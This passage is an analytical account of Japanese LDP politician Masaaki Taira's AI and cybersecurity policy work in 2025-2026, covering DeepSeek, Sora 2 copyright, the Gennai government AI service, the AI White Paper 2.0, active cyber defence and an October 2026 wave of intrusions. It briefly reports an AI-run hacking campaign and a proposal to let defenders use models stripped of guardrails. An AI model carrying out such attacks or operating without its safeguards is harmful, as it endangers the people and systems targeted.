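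Itsunori Onodera, the LDP's policy chief, went further than Taira and called for people to stop downloading DeepSeek after it described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, as Chinese territory. Taira's advice was narrower and easier to defend, since officials could leak confidential information through a chatbot whatever it said about the islands. The government had also warned that DeepSeek might store data on servers in China, where Chinese law would apply, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Toyota and SoftBank Block DeepSeek as Japanese Companies Ban the AI Model*. Taiwan had by then banned DeepSeek from its ministries.

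The second case was harder for Taira because it involved copyright. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos from written instructions, and users soon made clips of Japanese anime characters. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent infringement, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The next day, Taira said the government would require the company to follow Japanese rules and called for transparency and voluntary compliance, according to the Digital Agency's *平大臣記者会見(令和7年10月7日)* (2025).

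He gave more detail on television on 12 October, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The government had asked OpenAI to get rights holders' permission before letting users generate their characters, instead of leaving rights holders to object. Taira also wanted a way to pay them. He said OpenAI had agreed to a third request, to let rights holders ask for videos to be deleted.

The requests were consistent with his view that the law should deal with what a model produces and leave training largely unrestricted. But on 28 October, a week after Taira left office, the industry group CODA asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. CODA said that many Sora 2 videos closely resembled Japanese works and that Japanese law generally required prior permission, according to Particle News' *Japan's Entertainment Giants Demand OpenAI Stop Using Their Works*. Deleting a video does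 not address that complaint, because it does not change the model that made it.

The LDP member Akihisa Shiozaki suggested using Article 16 of the new AI Act to ask OpenAI about Sora 2's specifications, filters and record of deleting videos, according to Comics Beat. That might have produced useful information, but forcing OpenAI to change its product would still have required copyright law.

### Gennai and AI inside government

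Taira had more direct control over the government's own use of AI. On 27 May 2025 the government adopted a guideline on buying and using generative AI, under which each ministry was to appoint a chief AI officer. The same month, the Digital Agency gave its roughly 1,100 staff access to Gennai, a service its own engineers had built. The agency described the results in *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026).

Gennai offers general tools for chatting, writing and translation. By August it also had 20 specialised tools for tasks such as researching laws and searching past answers in the Diet. Between May and July, 717 people used the chat tool, 378 the writing tool and 324 the summarising tool. The agency counted anyone who had used a tool even once, so the figures do not show how many staff relied on them.

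The agency also used AI to help other ministries. The agriculture ministry wanted to test more than 20 hypotheses against about 8,000 farmers' answers to a survey on rice production. The agency estimated that AI cut the work from about two months for one official to three days. The agency also built a prototype for the police to find social media posts recruiting people for crimes, which reduced the number of posts officers had to check by about two-thirds. These are the agency's own figures, and it does not say how often the AI made mistakes.

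Gennai was still a trial within the Digital Agency when Taira left office. His successors planned to extend it to about 130,000 officials from May 2026.

### Insurance cards and local government systems

The government was also replacing paper health insurance cards with the My Number card, which Taira had promoted since his time as State Minister. In *New Year's Reflection by TAIRA Masaaki, Minister for Digital Transformation* (2025), he wrote that over 70% of people had the card. With the patient's consent, a doctor could use it to see past prescriptions and treatment. Patients who used the card also avoided the paperwork for the limit on high medical bills.

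He acknowledged that some people were hesitant. Existing paper cards would stay valid for up to a year, and anyone who had not registered a My Number card for insurance would automatically receive a certificate to use instead. Nobody therefore had to get the new card to see a doctor, but the government had to keep issuing paper. The dispute continued into 2025, when reporters asked Taira about a bill to revive the old cards, according to the Digital Agency's *平大臣記者会見(令和7年1月28日)* (2025).

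Moving local governments to standard computer systems was harder. Councils had bought or adapted their own software for tasks such as taxes and resident records, and the government wanted them to switch to common standards, preferably on a shared cloud service, by March 2026. In December 2024 Taira's agency kept that deadline but made exceptions. It expected about 2,167 systems, or 6.3% of the total, to need more time, and added five years to the fund that helps pay for the move, according to the Digital Agency's *平大臣記者会見(令和6年12月24日)* (2024).

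A delay of this size is not a disaster for a project covering more than 30,000 systems, and forcing every council to switch on time could have disrupted basic services. But the delay weakens the financial case for the move, because councils that switch late have to keep paying for their old systems, and the five-year extension suggests that the government expected to subsidise the transition well after the deadline.

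### The warning about election bots

In July 2025 the ruling coalition lost its majority in the upper house as well. Taira told the LDP's news service on 30 July that several private organisations had reported suspected foreign interference in the election. The newspaper Akita Sakigake Shimpo reported on 3 August that he wanted an investigation and a new government unit to lead the response. He said automated accounts might have spread divisive posts on social media, and called this a risk to democracy. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let's remember who did what"), an anonymous website that tracks politicians' statements, quotes both reports.

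Taira offered little evidence. In the quoted remarks he did not name the organisations or the country, or say how many accounts were involved. Suspicion of Russian bots had grown after a candidate from Sanseito, a right-wing populist party, gave an interview to Russian state media, but an interview is not evidence of a bot network. Taira's party had also just lost badly and had an obvious interest in an outside explanation. Even if the bots were real, showing that they changed many votes would require separate evidence.

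He was still right to ask for an investigation, since the cybersecurity minister should look into such reports even when they are unproven. In May 2026 the Diet created a National Intelligence Council and a National Intelligence Bureau, whose work includes countering foreign information operations. Kengo Ushiwaka (2026), a researcher at the defence ministry's institute, called this a step forward but thought Japan was still poorly prepared for disinformation on social media.

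### Leaving office

Taira's term ended on 21 October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba as prime minister and appointed Hisashi Matsumoto as Digital Minister. At his last press conference, Taira named the cyber defence law, the new cybersecurity office and the wider use of AI in government among his achievements, according to the Digital Agency's *平大臣退任記者会見(令和7年10月21日)* (2025). Five months after the AI Act passed, he advised his successor to work on data policy for the age of generative AI and on suitable AI regulation.

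## AI and cybersecurity work in the party since October 2025

Taira went back to party work when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister. He became head of the LDP's National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, acting head of its digital headquarters, and chair of the subcommittee on AI and web3. He was still leading the cybersecurity headquarters in November 2026, two months after Takaichi reshuffled her government, but it is less clear whether he kept the other two posts.

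He was again writing proposals for ministers, including those who now held his old job. None of his three roles gave him officials to direct or a budget.

### AI White Paper 2.0

The party published *AI White Paper 2.0* on 19 May 2026. Taira chaired the subcommittee that produced it. Akihisa Shiozaki, who had suggested using the AI Act against Sora 2, played a central part in compiling it. Two lawyers behind the 2024 draft law, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, sat on the working group.

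An annex by the LDP lists 26 meetings on AI and web3 between October 2025 and April 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke eight days after Taira left office. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, discussed artificial general intelligence in March. The 2024 list had no creators' groups. This time the party heard from a copyright-licensing body and from voice performers worried about AI, though only on 16 April, a week before the final meeting.

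The goal of the earlier papers was to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. This one starts from AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, and calls for three changes in how the government thinks.

The first is a move from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". Sovereign AI usually means a country builds its own general-purpose model. The party thought this too narrow, because a country with its own model could still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and software. It wanted Japan to keep control, or at least the ability to change suppliers, in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, and to use the best foreign products elsewhere. A military command system, for example, could connect to an ally's software, but Japan would control the storage of sensitive data and access to it. The party cited Gennai,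 the Digital Agency's AI service for officials, as a working example because it lets the government choose between models.

AI sovereignty also means making other countries depend on Japan. The party pointed out that Japanese companies have 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment and 78% for photoresist, a light-sensitive material used to print circuits.

This plan is more realistic than making everything at home, but its weakness is access to the most powerful models. The party noted that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because the model could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. A country without such a model has to ask for access. Japan's market share in chip materials gives it some bargaining power, but that power would be hard to use against an ally's company during a cyberattack.

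The second change is from asking what AI can do to asking what only humans can do. By this the party mainly meant that people should remain responsible for important decisions, even when a machine could make them. It accepted that AI would bring unemployment, unstable wages and wider gaps between regions, and called for retraining and stronger safety nets. It also wanted the education ministry to train 3,000 teachers that summer to use AI.

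To help creators, the party asked the Cabinet Office to demand explanations, including what data was used for training, from AI services that often produce infringing material. This could give rights holders evidence they now struggle to get, and it does not restrict training, which Taira had wanted to keep unrestricted.

### Safety, liability and binding rules

The third change is from arguing about the amount of regulation to "designing trust". The party wanted to combine rules with technical checks on AI systems and better public understanding of them. In the fifth chapter, it said that Japan had few effective ways to deal with AI problems that existing laws do not cover, and that parliament should stop waiting for a serious accident before it legislates. This is hard to reconcile with the opening chapter's claim that the AI Act had delivered the comprehensive legal framework the party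 wanted.

The most important proposal concerns Article 16 of the Act, under which the government investigates problems and asks companies for information. The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that refuse in bad faith. It argued that the United States, Europe and China had broad powers under their AI laws, and that in an emergency Japan must not have less information than they did. The lawyers had made the same argument in 2024.

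The party also asked the Cabinet Office to keep studying whether operators of AI that is especially important to society should have to report on their safety arrangements. Such a requirement would restore a small part of the 2024 draft. Both requests were for studies rather than bills.

The party proposed an expert panel on AI robots to consider registration, safety standards, insurance and liability for accidents. A new commission at the Digital Agency would review laws across ministries, including the rules on responsibility and compensation when AI acts with different degrees of independence. The party also wanted Japan to lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models and how to contain one that becomes a threat.

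The white paper also called on the government to double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office and consider merging its work with the Digital Agency's. In September 2026, Takaichi put her new Digital Minister, Furukawa, in charge of AI strategy as well. Two ministers had divided these jobs in Taira's time. The change fits the party's proposal, though Takaichi could have had other reasons for it.

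### More staff for AISI

Taira's subcommittee took up the AI Safety Institute before it started on the white paper. It heard from the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, on 26 November 2025 and discussed a draft of urgent proposals three weeks later. The party wanted the institute to grow from about 30 staff to 60, with its British counterpart as the benchmark. Takaichi then set a target of 200.

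Funding and recruitment came more slowly than targets. In the May white paper, the party was still asking the Cabinet Office to give AISI secure funding, more staff on loan from ministries, and salaries high enough to attract experts from Japan and abroad. Pay matters because the companies that build the most advanced models also want to hire the people who can test them.

The government meanwhile gave the institute more work. On 26 October 2026 Takaichi told ministers to draw on AISI's knowledge as they brought forward AI-assisted checks for weaknesses in their own systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office. On 6 November the cabinet released about ¥10 billion in emergency cybersecurity money, but divided it among the Cabinet Secretariat, the police and the Digital Agency.

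### AI-assisted hacking and payments by AI agents

The party's interest in AI safety increasingly concerned hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack on its own. Mythos then raised the prospect of attackers finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them. In the white paper, the party urged the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates the government's cyber defence, to act before the rest of the 2025 cyber defence law took effect. The party wanted the office to immediately check the systems of ministries and infrastructure companies, test their plans for keeping services running, and agree on how to share warnings.

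The government created its own programme, Project YATA-Shield, that same month in response to advances in AI, as Takaichi told a July meeting recorded by the Prime Minister's Office.

The financial sector has its own effort, Project Glasswing Japan. The party's white paper calls for the Financial Services Agency to work with industry associations and FISC, a centre that deals with financial companies' computer systems. Together they would use AI to look for weaknesses, rehearse attacks across the whole industry, set up early warnings and write guidelines for banks that use AI to defend themselves.

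The party also expected AI agents to start shopping and paying on people's behalf. Japanese law is written for transactions made by people or companies, so it is unclear who is bound when an agent spends more than its owner allowed. The party asked the government to settle such legal questions, support trials that combine agents with stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), and check whether payment systems could handle constant automated transactions. It warned that Japan might otherwise come to depend on foreign payment systems and foreign-currency tokens. The plan combined Taira's two earlier subjects, AI and web3, and gave blockchain a more practical purpose than the NFT boom had.

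### The emergency of October 2026

Much of the active cyber defence system that Taira had steered through the Diet started on 1 October 2026, including the power to disable attackers' computers. But the law's chapters on communications data, which would help the government find those computers, were not due to take effect until 22 November 2027.

In his 2025 lecture against the bill, the lawyer Kaido called disabling operations an unconstitutional pre-emptive attack and compared them to playing with fire. A mistaken operation on a foreign server could indeed provoke the country where the server is located. The law's main safeguards against this are consultation with the foreign minister and, when there is time, the oversight commission's prior approval.

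A wave of intrusions hit Japanese companies in the system's first weeks. Attackers stole personal data from businesses including financial and telecoms companies, and in some cases took images of customers' driving licences. On 9 October Taira told his party headquarters that cybersecurity had entered a new phase and that the country was in "a state of emergency", according to *相次ぐ不正アクセスは「有事」* (2026), an article in the online newspaper 日本時事新聞. He said the public, as well as the government, had to face the emergency.

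The National Cybersecurity Office was more cautious at the same meeting, saying it was unclear whether the incidents were connected or whether the attackers had used AI. Its advice was fairly ordinary: install updates quickly, check contractors' security, know what data you hold and watch for suspicious access. Taira had good reason to take the thefts seriously, but the causes known at that point were mostly familiar security failures.

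Intruders broke into a remote desktop service run by GMO Internet Group, manipulated customers' currency-trading accounts and demanded about ¥8 billion. GMO asked the government to use active cyber defence. Taira discussed the case in 東洋経済オンライン's *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(中)】｢約80億円要求｣GMOへの攻撃…国にできることは､経営者の責任は* (2026), the second of three interviews with the business publisher Toyo Keizai. He said the first question was whether the attack was a crime or a threat to national security, since active cyber defence was basically meant for the latter. He admitted the line was blurring. Ransomware had stopped container traffic at the port of Nagoya for about three days in 2023, and such an attack becomes a security matter if a state is behind it. He told companies in GMO's position to go to the police first and then share what they knew with the National Cybersecurity Office.

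That was a sensible limit on a power the state had held for only a few weeks. It also meant the law he had promoted offered little immediate help to the kind of company being attacked at the time.

### The proposals to Takaichi

Taira took his headquarters' proposals to Takaichi on 23 October. The party said Japan was on the eve of a cyber emergency and warned of an "AI saturation attack", in which AI strikes so many weaknesses at once that defenders cannot keep up. 日本時事新聞 described the text in detail, including its requests to 11 ministries and agencies.

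The party's main request was a response headquarters led from the prime minister's office. The headquarters would meet quickly after a serious attack to direct every ministry, with the National Cybersecurity Office as its secretariat. The party also wanted direct lines to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, market-rate pay for the best security specialists, and inspections of companies that play down large leaks.

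In a request that went well beyond the usual list, the party asked the Digital Agency to study making the My Number card compulsory, as a safer way for people to prove who they are. Taira had promoted the card for years, but as minister he had kept alternatives for people who did not want it. The idea has some connection to the thefts, because companies that check a card's chip have less need to keep photographs of driving licences. The party also proposed simple limits on how long companies keep such images, which would help too.

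The other request was to consider using domestic communications data to prevent attacks if foreign-related data proved insufficient. The party left this request out of its public announcement.

After the meeting, Taira told reporters that attackers were using AI to strike cheaply and that he wanted a system in place as soon as possible in which AI could defend by itself. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reported this, citing the newspaper Sankei Shimbun. Takaichi answered that her office would lead in building the necessary structure and speed up the ministries' work.

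The communications minister, Fujii, replied in more detail that day. He called all five of the party's requests to his ministry extremely important and said two expert panels and the next budget request would address them. The ministry had already started both panels, one of them in May, so his answer is better evidence that the party and the ministry agreed than that one had persuaded the other.

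Takaichi gathered the relevant ministers for the first time on 26 October and again on 6 November, when they discussed an emergency package covering basic precautions, investigation, responses to attacks and help for victims. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she told Furukawa to study changes to the 2025 law so that the government could collect more information about attacks on Japan. She wanted infrastructure companies to report an attack within hours if possible, and the same day at the latest. Under the existing rules, a first report is due "promptly", with no set number of hours, and a second within 30 days.

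The package did not give Taira everything. 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026) pointed out that Takaichi had not mentioned the response headquarters. It also broke down the emergency money:

| Body | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | ¥4.1 billion | Cybersecurity equipment and licences |
| Digital Agency | ¥3.8 billion | Security of its own systems |
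| Cabinet Secretariat | ¥2.0 billion | AI-assisted checks of important government systems |

About 90% of the Digital Agency's share was for the Government Solution Service, an IT service shared by ministries. The service had suffered a break-in.

Taira defended the idea of a headquarters in the third interview, published by Toyo Keizai the day after the package. The interviewers asked why Japan needed one when it already had a new law and a new cybersecurity office. He compared the situation to the early days of COVID-19 and to typhoons and earthquakes, when the government routinely sets up a headquarters. He said voters in his district were frightened and some asked whether their bank deposits were safe (he thought they basically were).

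The comparison is persuasive for an attack that stops trains or power supplies, when several ministries must act within hours. It is less persuasive for data thefts across many private companies, where the urgent work is patching software and warning customers. The government already had a Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, which Takaichi had convened in July, so a new body would need clearer powers to be worth adding.

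### Domestic data and secrecy

The 2025 law leaves out communications between two points inside Japan, following the advice of the expert panel that prepared it. In a summary of its discussions, the panel said that it was especially necessary to analyse traffic involving foreign countries, and that there was no particular need to analyse the essential content of people's communications.

A practical reason to go further is that attackers can hijack home routers and other household devices and use them as relays. If a relay and its target are both in Japan, the last step of an attack looks like ordinary domestic traffic. The communications ministry was already working on this problem, but its approach was to try to stop criminals from hijacking the devices.

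The objections to the 2025 law apply more strongly to domestic data. Nearly everyone in Japan sends messages that never leave the country, so a faulty filter or an official who abused the system could affect far more people. Kaido had doubted that the oversight commission could protect privacy even under the narrower law. Nobody could yet tell whether Kaido was right, or whether the party's condition that foreign-related data must first prove insufficient had been met, because the government would not start collecting that data until late 2027.

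Taira said in the third interview, in a reply about the secrecy of communications that Toyo Keizai used as a heading, that the government does not look at the contents at all. He had defended the 2025 law in the same way. Neither answer addresses records of who contacted whom, which would be much more revealing if they covered domestic life.

On 6 November, Takaichi asked for a study of how the National Cybersecurity Office could detect and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, using other major countries as a guide. She avoided the phrase "domestic communications". The system could be limited to companies that agree to it, or to traffic from abroad, but it could also become the expansion that Taira's party had asked her to consider.

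### Tamaki's criticism and the speed of AI

On 27 October, Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said that active cyber defence might already be obsolete, less than four weeks after much of it had taken effect. 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026) reported his argument that AI was now being used for both attack and defence, at a speed the system was not designed for. His party had submitted its own cyber defence bill in 2024 and voted for the government's in 2025. He admitted that he had not thought about the most advanced AI at all when his party wrote its bill.

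Tamaki was most concerned about guardrails, the restrictions that make commercial AI models refuse to help with hacking. They put defenders who obey the rules at a disadvantage, because criminals can use models without them. He proposed a law that would let the government and Japanese companies use unrestricted models from American developers on certain conditions. He recognised that removing the restrictions carelessly would lead to new crimes, and had not yet said who would qualify.

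His complaint about speed is plausible, because the consultations and approvals that the 2025 law requires take longer than an automated attack. But those steps exist because the state is breaking into someone else's computer, possibly in another country. Letting defenders use stronger AI on their own networks would raise fewer legal problems than speeding up attacks on foreign servers.

Taira agreed with much of Tamaki's diagnosis. In the first interview, published on 5 November, he told Toyo Keizai that he had predicted a world of "AI against AI" in the Diet while he was minister. If so, he expected the problem while promoting a law that, according to Tamaki, was not designed to handle it. His party proposed closer contact with the American developers and using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. It did not propose lifting guardrails by law.

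In its October proposals two weeks earlier, his party had expected AI saturation attacks in the near future, but Taira now said they had begun. Earlier in the interview, when asked about the attacks on companies since he left office, he had mentioned the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. That case showed that AI could run much of a hacking campaign, but not that AI was behind the thefts from Japanese companies that autumn.
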